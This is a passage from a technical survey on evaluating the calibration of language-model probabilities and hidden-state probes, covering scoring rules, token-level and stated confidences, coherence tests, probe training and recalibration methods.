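Berta and colleagues instead fit a recalibration on part of the data and measure how much it improves the score on the rest. An imperfect recalibration finds only some of the possible improvement, so the estimate is too low on average. They tested 17 methods on 176 classifiers, with simulated outcomes so that they knew the true calibration error. Most methods that fitted and evaluated on the same data overestimated the absolute error, which ECE is meant to measure, in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of the new method. However, the new method's typical estimate was 84% of the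 true absolute error and 37% of the true squared error, so a low value is weak evidence of good calibration. The classifiers were not language models, and many were already well calibrated.

A *reliability diagram* plots the observed frequency against the forecast, so a calibrated source's points lie on the diagonal. Unlike ECE, it shows the direction of the errors. B's points are at (0.95, 0.8) and (0.05, 0.2), below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left, which is the usual pattern of overconfidence. A source whose forecasts were all 15 points too high would have the same ECE, but all its points would lie below the diagonal. The diagram should include a histogram of the forecasts, because a point far from the diagonal may represent only three claims. Isotonic regression can replace the bins here too.

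### Ranking without calibration

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. B's 50 true and 50 false claims make 2,500 pairs. The true claim has the higher forecast in 1,600 of them, and 800 are ties, so B's AUROC is (1,600 + 400)/2,500 = 0.80. C's is 0.70 and A's is 0.50.

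Applying a strictly increasing function to the forecasts preserves the order of every pair, including ties, so it cannot change the AUROC. If B's forecasts were 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 0.95 and 0.05, its AUROC would still be 0.80, but its calibration error would rise from 0.15 to 0.29.

Unlike most common recalibration methods, isotonic regression can change the AUROC, because it can give different forecasts the same value. In the earlier example with five claims, it gave the same value to a true claim forecast at 0.3 and a false one forecast at 0.6. This turned a wrongly ordered pair into a tie and raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.92. Such a gain comes from fitting and scoring on the same outcomes and may not hold on new claims.

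Discrimination and calibration can also move in opposite directions in real probes. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on questions paired with answers. In some tests, adding worked examples to the prompt made the probes more accurate but worse calibrated. The researchers attribute the worse calibration to overconfidence.

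### What to report

| Measure | Best of A, B and C | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | B | Poor calibration and poor discrimination combined | Which of the two caused a high score |
| Reliability and resolution terms | A and C on reliability, B on resolution | Calibration and discrimination separately | Some errors within bins, if there are bins |
| Log score | C | The same as the Brier score, with more weight on confident errors | Differences beyond the clipping value |
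| ECE | A and C | The average gap between forecasts and frequencies | Discrimination, the direction of errors, and errors that cancel within a bin |
| Reliability diagram | A and C | Where forecasts are too high or too low | Small differences, when there are few claims |
| AUROC | B | How well forecasts rank true claims above false ones | Calibration |

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the log score. A reasonable minimum for comparing a probe with a model's output probabilities is the Brier score with its decomposition, the log score with its clipping value, a reliability diagram, AUROC and the base rate.

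The decomposition of the Brier score shows which source is better calibrated, and the reliability diagram shows whether a simple adjustment could correct the worse one. The log score penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. AUROC shows whether one source would still rank claims better than the other after rescaling. With the base rate, a reader can convert the Brier score into a skill score.

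## How is a probability obtained from the model itself, and what goes wrong?

A probe gives one number for each hidden state, but different ways of getting a probability from a model's output often disagree. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open-weight model, whether a label such as "neutral" applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. The sum was off by 0.29 on average for token-level probabilities and by 0.12 for stated probabilities. A probe that beats one of these methods might lose to another, so the comparison needs a strong baseline from the model's output.

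### The likelihood of an answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

In practice, researchers add up the logarithms of these probabilities. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, used such sums to test 16 fairly small models on facts such as where a man named Balach Marri died. They wrote one sentence for each candidate ("Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", "Balach Marri died in Iran") and computed its log-likelihood, ℓ. They then turned the log-likelihoods into probabilities that add up to 1:

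P(candidate i) = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

For example, two candidates with log-likelihoods of −20 and −23 get probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Most of the 16 models were overconfident when their probabilities were calculated this way.

Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.64 and a six-token answer only 0.26. A common correction divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens. If the two sentences in the example have ten tokens each, their values become −2.0 and −2.3, and the probabilities become 0.57 and 0.43. The same candidate wins, but its probability has dropped from 0.95 to 0.57 because the researcher chose to divide by length. The correction can also raise the score of a wrong answer. Suppose a wrong name has five tokens, the first with a probability of 0.05 and the rest with probabilities near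 1, because the start of the name gives away the rest. The whole name has a probability of about 0.05, but its average per token, the fifth root of 0.05, is 0.55. Kissling and colleagues chose their way of combining tokens by checking which one gave the best accuracy and calibration.

Without a fixed list of candidates, an answer's probability is also split over its wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" in an example from Kadavath and colleagues. If these get 0.45 and 0.35, the model names the right man at least 80% of the time, so each probability alone is too low. A model can also give every token of a false sentence a high probability when each word naturally follows the ones before it. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) mentions the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows".

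### Option letters

Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems. The researcher labels the options with letters and reads the probability the model gives each letter as the next token, so each answer is a single token with one wording. If the letters A, B and C get 0.02, 0.90 and 0.04, dividing by their total of 0.96 gives B a renormalised probability of 0.94.

Kadavath and colleagues tested this format on models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models had been trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns them into assistants. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of questions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved examples.

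The renormalised probabilities always add up to 1, so they show how good each option is relative to the others, even if all the options are wrong. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above" to see whether the models could judge options on their own merits. Accuracy and calibration both got much worse. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 solved examples did not help.

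Models can also favour particular letters or positions, regardless of the options' content. Suppose Glasgow gets 0.8 when it is option A of two and 0.6 when it is option B. Averaging over both orders gives 0.7, which largely cancels the bias. Li and colleagues rotated the order of the options from one question to the next, so that a preference for one letter wouldn't always favour the same label, but each individual probability is still biased. Removing the bias from a single question requires asking it with the options in several orders, and three options can be ordered in six ways.

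### P(True)

P(True) is the model's probability that a proposed answer is correct. It suits open questions because it works for answers of any length or wording. Kadavath and colleagues' prompt offers the choices "(A) True" and "(B) False", and P(True) is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B. A preference for the letter A would therefore raise every P(True) value.

With no solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding 20 examples mainly improved calibration, with a smaller improvement in AUROC. The model also did better when the prompt included five of its own sampled answers before the one it had to judge. For example, a prompt about the third US president lists James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington, followed by the question of whether James Monroe is correct.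 Including sampled answers helped more with short answers than with long ones such as computer programs. In a story-completion task and a programming task, combining 20 examples with five sampled answers gave the lowest Brier scores.

Models seem to judge their own answers less accurately than answers written by people. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary of what it classifies as valid, or that the model may simply be overconfident about them. P(True) may therefore work well on human-written true and false statements but less well on the model's own answers.

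P(True) also depends on how a statement is written. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) rewrote true and false statements with typos or unusual word order, translated them, or negated them. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, both P(True) and a linear probe had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the unaltered statements. As the altered statements became less like ordinary text, the AUROC of P(True) fell about one and a half times as fast as the probe's. However, the researchers trained a new probe on each altered version, while P(True) had only six examples in its prompt. The result doesn't show that a probe trained on unaltered statements would have done better than P(True).

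### Probability on other tokens

Renormalising over "Yes" and "No" discards the probability of every other reply, which can be most of the total. Suppose a model is asked "Is Sting a police officer?" and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.02. Dividing by their total of 0.08 raises "Yes" to 0.75, which looks like a fairly confident wrong answer. But the other 0.92 is on tokens that start other replies, such as "Sting is a musician." If nine in ten of these replies imply that he is not a police officer and the rest imply that he is, the model would wrongly call him one only about 15% of the time (0.06 + 0.1 × 0.92).

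In the earlier version of this example, "yes" had 0.70 and "no" had 0.20, so renormalising only raised "yes" to 0.78. The total before renormalising, often called the *mass*, distinguishes the two cases, so researchers should report it.

Some of the missing probability may be on other spellings of the same answer, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. Li and colleagues added up the probabilities of all such variants among the 100 most likely tokens. The median total was 0.97, so little was missing for most questions. Totals were lower when they asked whether one of two labels applied, and about 30% of those questions fell below 0.8. Leaving out the cases with low totals reduced the inconsistency on these questions from 0.34 to 0.28, so missing probability explained only a small part of it.

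### Reasoning before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning, a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If the reasoning ends with "so he is not a police officer", the answer token is almost certain to be "No", because the model only has to repeat a conclusion it has already written. A probability of 0.99 at this point shows that the answer follows from the reasoning, but the reasoning may be wrong.

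The probability of an answer before any reasoning is an average over all the chains r that the model might write:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

Suppose seven in ten chains end in "yes" and three end in "no", and the model always gives the final answer token a probability of 0.99. The average probability of "yes" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.70. But a researcher who looks at only one chain sees 0.99 for whichever answer that chain reached. Averaging the probabilities from several sampled chains solves this problem, and so does counting how often their answers agree.

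The improvement can be large. Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on school mathematics problems. The confidence it stated after one chain of thought had an AUROC of 0.55, little better than guessing, while agreement among five chains had an AUROC of 0.93. The average improvement across all five datasets was smaller, from 0.56 to 0.73.

### Calibration after post-training

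Training a language model to predict text pushes its probabilities towards the frequencies of different continuations. Most chat models then go through *post-training*, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer and so pushes the probabilities of those answers towards 1.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) became the standard reference for this loss of calibration. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) reproduced the finding in *Just Ask for Calibration* with Llama-2-70B, whose original and chat versions are both public. Post-training generally made the model's token-level probabilities less well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues had found the same in a small experiment, but they largely repaired the calibration on three different tests with a single adjustment that made all the probabilities less extreme. Their setting lowers a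 probability of 0.99 to about 0.86. The problem was thus mostly that the probabilities were too extreme, although they warn that more intensive training might do harm that such an adjustment cannot undo.

There is less evidence for models from 2025 and 2026, many of which don't give users access to token probabilities. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B for consistency, but their results also give some indication of calibration. Each text had exactly one of three labels, so the statement "the label is X" was true a third of the time and "the label is not X" two thirds of the time. The model's token-level probabilities averaged 0.24 and 0.50, about 10 and 17 percentage points too low. Its stated probabilities averaged 0.34 and 0.71, much closer to the true shares. Li and colleagues did not test a version of the model without post-training, so the cause of these errors is unclear.

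### Asking for a number

To get a stated probability, Tian and colleagues asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess was correct, and told the model to write nothing else. They also tried several variations:

- asking for two or four guesses, each with a probability
- asking for the guess first and for its probability in a second message
- asking for step-by-step reasoning before the guess
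- asking for a phrase such as "almost certain", which they converted to a number using a survey of 123 people.

*Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) describes prompts with confidence categories and with numerical ratings on different scales. The prompts included examples so that different models would reply in a usable format.

The choice of prompt mattered a great deal. These are some of Tian and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 on 1,000 science exam questions. The last column gives the Brier score after a simple rescaling of the probabilities.

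| Method | ECE | Brier score, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.256 | 0.223 |
| P(True), estimated from samples | 0.312 | 0.309 |
| One guess and its probability | 0.234 | 0.214 |
| Four guesses and their probabilities | 0.065 | 0.209 |
| One guess, probability in a second message | 0.340 | 0.268 |
| Reasoning, one guess, probability in a second message | 0.323 | 0.296 |

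Asking for four guesses instead of one cut the ECE by almost three quarters. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. But after rescaling, the Brier scores of the two prompts differed by only 0.005, so rescaling could also provide most of the improvement from the extra guesses. The methods can also produce different answers to the same question, so the scores don't all refer to the same events.

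The study is best known for concluding that the stated probabilities of assistants such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 are better calibrated than their "conditional probabilities". Most of these models did not provide token-level probabilities, so the study estimated an answer's conditional probability as its share of ten sampled answers. By the rescaled Brier score, the advantage also depends on the questions. On trivia questions, sample agreement scored better than the one-guess prompt for four of the five models, including GPT-4 (0.077 against 0.084). On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, GPT-4's stated probabilities scored much better than sample agreement (0.227 against 0.362). Repeated sampling fails on such questions because a model can repeat the same misconception every time.

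Xiong and colleagues tested five prompts. One asks about an answer in a new chat session, so the model can't see that it wrote the answer. That prompt improved on a plain request most consistently on GPT-4, while asking for several guesses worked best on GPT-3.5. No prompt was best on every dataset.

### Round numbers

In tests by Xiong and colleagues, models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5, regardless of how often they were right. With the plain prompt, GPT-3 had an average ECE of 0.52 and an average AUROC of 0.51, while GPT-4 had an average ECE of 0.18 and an average AUROC of 0.63. The researchers suggest that the models imitate how people write about their confidence.

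Newer models still do this. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B stated 960 probabilities but used only eight different values. About 70% of the probabilities were either 0.95 or 0.05.

Rounding does little harm to the Brier score. Moving a correct probability to the nearest multiple of 0.05 changes it by at most 0.025, which adds at most about 0.0006 to the expected score. Clustering does more harm because it lowers resolution, which recalibration can't restore. If a model states 90% for two equally large groups of answers, one 99% correct and the other 71% correct, failing to separate them adds 0.0196 to its Brier score.

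Reasoning can make the clustering worse. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step about the school mathematics problems, it got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was 0.064, which Xiong and colleagues describe as near-optimal. Its Brier score must also have been 0.064, the share of wrong answers. Always saying 93.6% would have scored 0.060, so the stated probabilities had slightly negative skill. Tian and colleagues tried three ways of combining reasoning with stated probabilities on GPT-3.5, including having the model reason just before giving the probability. None noticeably improved calibration.

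A model that states a probability before answering can only estimate P(IK), because there is no answer to judge yet. Before settling on trained classifiers to estimate P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues asked "With what confidence could you answer this question?", with replies in steps of 10%, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

### Missing numbers

A model can also refuse to give a number, put it in a paragraph where it is hard to extract, or reach its output limit before giving it. Even when a program finds the number, its scale can be unclear. A reply of "1" might mean 1% or certainty, and a program that expects percentages will read "0.9" as 0.9% even if it stands for 90%.

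Recent studies handle replies without a usable probability in different ways. Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, searched each reply for a number between 0 and 100 and planned to record replies without one as missing, but every reply contained one. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, accepted only replies in an exact format and repeated any request that failed. For their main model, about 4,100 of 345,500 requests needed at least one repeat, mostly because of usage limits and errors at the provider.

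Missing probabilities matter most when they are more common on hard questions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It states a probability of 90% for 900 of its answers, and 810 of those are right. It states no probability for the other 100, half of which are right. Its Brier score on the 900 is 0.09. A probe that gives 90% on the same 900 questions and 50% on the other 100 scores 0.106 over all 1,000. The model appears better, although it and the probe give identical probabilities on the 900 questions where both give one. The comparison should either use only those 900 questions for both or fill in the missing probabilities by a rule chosen in advance. Either way, it should report the *coverage*, the share of questions for which the model stated a probability, which is 90% here.

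### Which event the model is asked about

A prompt may not make clear which event the probability refers to. Orth and colleagues studied this with statements such as "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working". One can ask how likely the TV is to work, supposing that Mark is wearing socks, and the answer may be high because most TVs work. One can also ask how probable or acceptable the whole "if" statement is. The statement sounds odd because socks have nothing to do with TVs.

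They put all three questions to four open-weight models for 144 such statements. The link between a statement's two halves affected the ratings even after the analysis accounted for the conditional probability. It should have made no further difference if the models treated the probability of an "if" statement as a conditional probability. Qwen 2.5 72B rated statements whose first half supported the second about 0.30 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than statements with unrelated halves. These ratings combine the questions about probability and acceptability, but switching between the two moved this model's ratings by only 0.03. Asking for the probability of an "if" statement therefore did not reliably produce a conditional probability. A safer prompt states the condition as a fact and asks only about the outcome.

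### Dutch books

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti showed that someone can make a Dutch book against a set of probabilities exactly when the probabilities are *incoherent*, meaning they contradict each other. Andrews and Sarkar used this result to measure incoherence in language models without needing to know any outcomes.

Researchers gave 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stock's returns on the previous 60 trading days and asked about the next day's return. They divided all possible returns into four ranges and asked about each range and each combination of two or three ranges, for a total of 14 events. They asked each question in a separate session and repeated the test for 100 pairs of stock and date.

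In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave a probability of 0.8167 that the return would fall in either. A bettor can buy a bet on each range for a total of 0.7833 and sell a bet on the combination for 0.8167. The payouts cancel whatever the return is, so the bettor keeps 0.0334. Dividing by the three bets gives a profit of 0.0111 per unit staked, which is the study's measure of incoherence. The whole set of probabilities could also be made coherent by changing each one by at most 0.0111, and no smaller limit would be enough.

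The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models tended to have better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, exactly 7 of the 14 events happen on any day, and a forecaster who treats the four ranges as equally likely always scores 0.214. Even the best model was only slightly better than that, presumably because daily stock returns are hard to predict.

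Coherence is also possible without accuracy. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent.

Andrews and Sarkar then changed the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model:

| Change to the prompt | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| Asking about all 14 events at once | Fell almost to zero |
| Asking about an event and its opposite together | Fell |
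| Adding how often past returns fell in each range | Fell |
| Asking about two events that overlap or exclude each other | Rose |
| Naming the company | Rose slightly |
| Adding a news headline about the company | Rose strongly |
| Adding instructions for making the forecast | Rose strongly |

In separate tests, the researchers also added irrelevant remarks from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of these remarks made the forecasts less coherent, and some increased incoherence about tenfold. The largest increases came from a remark expressing optimism and one from someone who claimed to know little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%.

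The study measured how these changes affected coherence, not the Brier score. A prompt that produces more coherent forecasts is a good candidate for a baseline, but its forecasts still need testing against outcomes.

### What averaging can fix

Incoherence raises the Brier score, and averaging removes part of the increase. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. The second answer implies a probability of 0.4 for the claim, and the average of 0.7 and 0.4 is 0.55. If the claim is true, the squared errors of 0.7 and 0.4 are 0.09 and 0.36. Their mean is 0.225, compared with an error of 0.2025 for 0.55. If the claim is false, the corresponding figures are 0.325 and 0.3025. Averaging the probabilities lowers the mean squared error by 0.0225 in both cases.

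This is an example of a general identity. For any set of forecasts of the same event,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Averaging over prompts therefore never gives a worse Brier score than the prompts' mean score, though a single excellent prompt can beat the average. Qwen3.8-27B's token-level probabilities for a statement and its negation should sum to 1, but the sum was off by 0.29 on average. Averaging the statement's probability with one minus the negation's probability would have lowered the Brier score by at least 0.02 below the mean score of the two.

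The identity also explains when averaging helps little. Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five replies to the same prompt and found only a modest gain in coherence, because GPT-OSS-120B gave identical replies all five times in 95% of cases, so there was usually no variance to remove. Averaging over different prompts, such as rewordings, negations or different orders of the options, makes more sense.

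Kissling and colleagues averaged the probabilities from five rewordings of each statement. For OPT-6.7B, one of the larger models they tested, the Brier score fell from 0.187 to 0.144 when they chose the most common answer, and to 0.110 when they chose the answer with the lowest confidence. These figures probably overstate the benefit. The first rule counted cases without enough agreement as having no calibration error. The second selected answers that are probably wrong more often, and a low probability for a wrong answer earns a good score. Using five rewordings also took about five times as much computation.

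One method that Xiong and colleagues tested combines agreement among sampled replies with their stated confidences. For each answer, it adds up the confidences of the replies that gave it and divides by the total for all replies. If three replies give Glasgow with 90% confidence and two give York with 60%, Glasgow gets 2.7/3.9 = 0.69, compared with 0.60 from counting replies alone. Another method uses only the order in which the model lists its guesses, not the stated numbers. With GPT-4, it had an average ECE of 0.069 on six datasets, compared with 0.120 for simple agreement.

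### A checklist for the output baseline

A researcher who spends weeks choosing a probe's layer and settings, but tries only one prompt, gives the probe an unfair advantage. Choosing the best of many prompts on the test questions would bias the result the other way, because some prompts do well by luck. The choice should therefore use separate validation questions. A strong baseline would meet these conditions:

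1. The prompt names the event in full, and it is the same event that the probe's labels record.
2. The baseline includes a stated probability and, where the model provides them, token-level probabilities. For open questions, P(True) has solved examples in its prompt.
3. The researcher tries several prompts, including one that asks for several guesses and one that asks about the answer in a new session, and selects by Brier score on the validation questions.
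4. Token-level probabilities include different spellings of the same answer, and the report gives the mass before renormalising.
5. The final probability is an average over different option orders or wordings, or over a claim and its negation.
6. If the model reasons before answering, the probability comes from several chains of thought.
7. The prompt contains no remarks or background that the forecast doesn't need, unless they improve the score on the validation questions.
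8. The rules for reading replies and for handling missing numbers are in place before the test. The report gives the coverage, and both sources have scores for the same questions.
9. The report gives the exact prompts, the model version and the sampling settings, together with scores before and after any recalibration.

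## How does a probe's output become a probability?

A probe learns its scale entirely from labelled answers, which a language model doesn't need in order to produce token probabilities. The probe's calibration therefore depends on the number of labels, how the researcher fits the weights, and how they convert the raw score to a number between 0 and 1.

### The training recipe

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026), probes predict whether five open-weight models answered questions correctly. The recipe is fairly typical:

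1. The model answers 1,800 questions, and a program marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer.
2. The model then reads a prompt asking how likely its answer is to be correct. The researcher stores the hidden state at the last token of this prompt, at every eighth layer.
3. The researcher sets aside 40% of the questions for the final test, and a tenth of the rest for validation. This leaves 972 for training.
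4. A logistic regression, which is the probe formula with weights chosen to minimise the log score, learns to predict the labels at each layer.
5. The layer with the lowest ECE on the validation questions supplies the final probe, which then gets its score on the test questions.

Both the token position and the layer affect a probe's calibration. On factual questions, probes had an average ECE of 0.161 before the model answered and 0.104 afterwards. Middle layers usually worked best. For example, after Llama 3.1 8B had answered, the factual probe's ECE was 0.09 at layer 16 and 0.18 at layer 32, the last layer.

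Choosing the layer by ECE is risky, because ECE doesn't measure discrimination and is noisy with only 108 validation questions. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses the layer with the lowest log score instead. It also keeps all statements about the same city in the same data split, so a probe can't do well on the test by memorizing cities.

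### Why the average matches the base rate

Logistic regression usually minimises the total log score plus a penalty on large weights:

Loss = n × log score + (λ/2) Σ wⱼ²

where n is the number of training examples and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The sigmoid's input, z = w·h + b, is called the *logit*. The slope of one example's log score with respect to its logit is p − y. Because raising b raises every logit by the same amount and the penalty leaves out b, the slope of the whole loss with respect to b is Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ). This slope must be zero at the minimum, so Σpᵢ = Σyᵢ, and the probe's average probability on the training examples equals their base rate.

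Without a penalty, the errors also sum to zero when we weight them by any single activation: Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)hᵢⱼ = 0 for every j. *Probability calibration*, a documentation page for scikit-learn, the Python library that Kale used, mentions this "balance property" in explaining why logistic regression is often well calibrated without further adjustment.

However, balance is a weaker condition than calibration. Forecaster B's probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 average to the base rate of 0.5, but each is 15 points too extreme. The match also holds only for the base rate of the training data. Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers exceeded 65%, and a probe trained on such a mixture carries that mixture's base rate over to other questions.

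### Many dimensions and few labels

A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, far more than Kale's 972 training examples, so a linear probe can almost always separate those examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Each example gives one equation, w·h + b = 1 if the answer is right or w·h + b = −1 if it is wrong. There are more unknown weights than equations, so a solution exists unless some hidden states are combinations of others.

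Multiplying w and b by 10 changes the logits to 10 and −10, and the probabilities to 0.99995 and 0.00005. This lowers the log score, and larger weights lower it further. Without a penalty, the weights would therefore keep growing, and the probabilities would approach the training labels of 0 and 1. But the probe would also give probabilities close to 0 or 1 for new questions, including those it got wrong.

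The penalty stops this growth. Take the simplest possible case, a probe with one weight and two training examples: a true claim with h = 1 and a false one with h = −1. By symmetry, b is 0. These are the results for different penalties:

| Penalty λ | Weight | Probability for the true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 2.13 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| 0 | grows without limit | approaches 1 |

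Every row uses the same data, so the penalty alone determines how confident the probe is. A very large λ causes the opposite problem by pulling every probability towards the base rate. Choosing λ by the log or Brier score on validation questions makes sense, although Kale kept the library's default.

Reducing the number of dimensions also helps. Kale first compressed each hidden state to 128 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the hidden states vary most. Training on more labeled examples helps too. Across the five models, the average ECE of the probes applied after the answer fell from 0.245 with 25 labeled examples to 0.167 with 500.

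A probe can also be trained on probabilities instead of labels of 0 and 1. Kale trained a probe on hidden states from before the answer to predict the output of another probe, which read hidden states from after the answer. On factual questions, this lowered the ECE from 0.161 to 0.133. The method beat ordinary training even with 25 examples, but the probe that supplied the targets was trained on the full training set, so the method still needed many labels.

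### Log loss and Brier loss

A researcher can also train a probe to minimise the Brier score directly. Both scores are strictly proper, so the choice between them wouldn't matter with unlimited data and a probe that could represent the true probabilities. In practice it can matter, because training corrects mistakes at different speeds under the two scores.

Training adjusts the weights in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to the logit. For log loss, the slope is p − y. For Brier loss, the slope with respect to p is 2(p − y), and the sigmoid's own slope is p(1 − p), so the product is

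2(p − y)p(1 − p)

The last two factors almost vanish when p is close to 0 or 1. These are the slopes for a false claim:

| Probe's probability | Log loss | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.294 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.162 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.020 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.002 |

With Brier loss, a false claim changes the probe's weights most when the probe gives it a probability of about 0.67. At 0.999 it changes them very little, although the mistake is worse, so a probe that starts out confidently wrong can stay that way for a long time. The weak correction helps when the label itself is wrong, because a single bad label can't move the weights very far. Brier loss also doesn't guarantee that the average predicted probability matches the base rate, because the condition at the minimum is Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 0.

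All this applies to probes with a sigmoid. If the probe's output p is just w·h + b, the slope of the squared error with respect to p is 2(p − y), which doesn't approach zero for confident mistakes, and the average output again matches the base rate. However, the output can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

### Scores that are not probabilities

Some methods for finding a direction in the hidden states produce scores with no natural probability scale.

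The *difference of class means* is the simplest way to choose the probe's direction, w. The researcher averages the hidden states of the true statements and subtracts the average for the false ones. A statement's score measures how far its hidden state lies in that direction. Doubling every hidden state while keeping the length of w fixed would double every score, but the statements would be no more likely to be true.

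A *maximum-margin probe*, such as a support vector machine, uses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between true and false examples. Examples at the edge of the gap get a score of 1 or −1. A score of 2 means an example is twice as far from the boundary, and could correspond to a probability of 0.7 on one dataset and 0.99 on another.

*Contrast-consistent search*, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues, uses no labels at all. It takes a statement and its negation and trains a probe with a sigmoid to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

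(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises answers such as 0.5 for both. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.04, while 1 and 0 have a loss of 0, so training pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 however often the probe is right. Swapping 1 and 0 gives the same loss, so the method can't determine which end of the scale means "true". The output lies between 0 and 1, but training doesn't fit it to observed frequencies.

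### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Recalibration on labelled examples can turn all of these scores into probabilities. These examples must not come from the probe's training data. A probe with thousands of weights may separate the classes perfectly in its training data, and a recalibration map fitted to those scores would treat the probe's classifications as always correct.

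*Temperature scaling* divides the logit by a single number T:

p = sigmoid(z/T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Forecaster B's 0.95 has a logit of 2.94, and the correct 0.8 has a logit of 1.39, so T = 2.12 corrects B's forecasts at both ends. But temperature scaling always leaves 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct a source whose probabilities are all too high.

*Platt scaling* adds a shift:

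p = sigmoid(a·s + c)

Here s is the raw score, and the researcher chooses a and c to minimise the log score. Suppose a maximum-margin probe gives a score of 2 to a group of claims of which 80% are true, and −1 to a group of which 20% are true. The logits of 0.8 and 0.2 are 1.386 and −1.386, so 2a + c = 1.386 and −a + c = −1.386, which gives a = 0.924 and c = −0.462. A score of 0, which lies on the probe's boundary, then becomes a probability of 0.39.

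Platt scaling also works on sources that already give probabilities. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) applies it to the logits of a model's confidences, with a = 0.25 and c = −0.45 for one group of decisions. With these values, a confidence of 0.999, the median in that group, becomes 0.78, and a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.52.

Descriptions of the method differ in what they use as s. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) uses the classifier's raw score, while *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) uses the probability p itself. The second version can't leave well-calibrated probabilities unchanged, because no values of a and c make sigmoid(a·p + c) equal to p everywhere. If s is the logit of p, setting a = 1 and c = 0 returns p exactly. This difference matters when a comparison applies the same recalibration to both the probe and the model's output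 probabilities.

*Isotonic regression*, which is also used to measure miscalibration, can replace these formulas with a step function that never falls as the score rises. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) traces the use of isotonic regression for recalibration to a 2002 paper by Zadrozny and Elkan, who applied it to support vector machines and other classifiers. According to *proxymate* (2026), Platt scaling converges on the right probabilities as data accumulate if the true relationship between score and frequency is a sigmoid, while isotonic regression requires only that the frequency never falls as the score rises.

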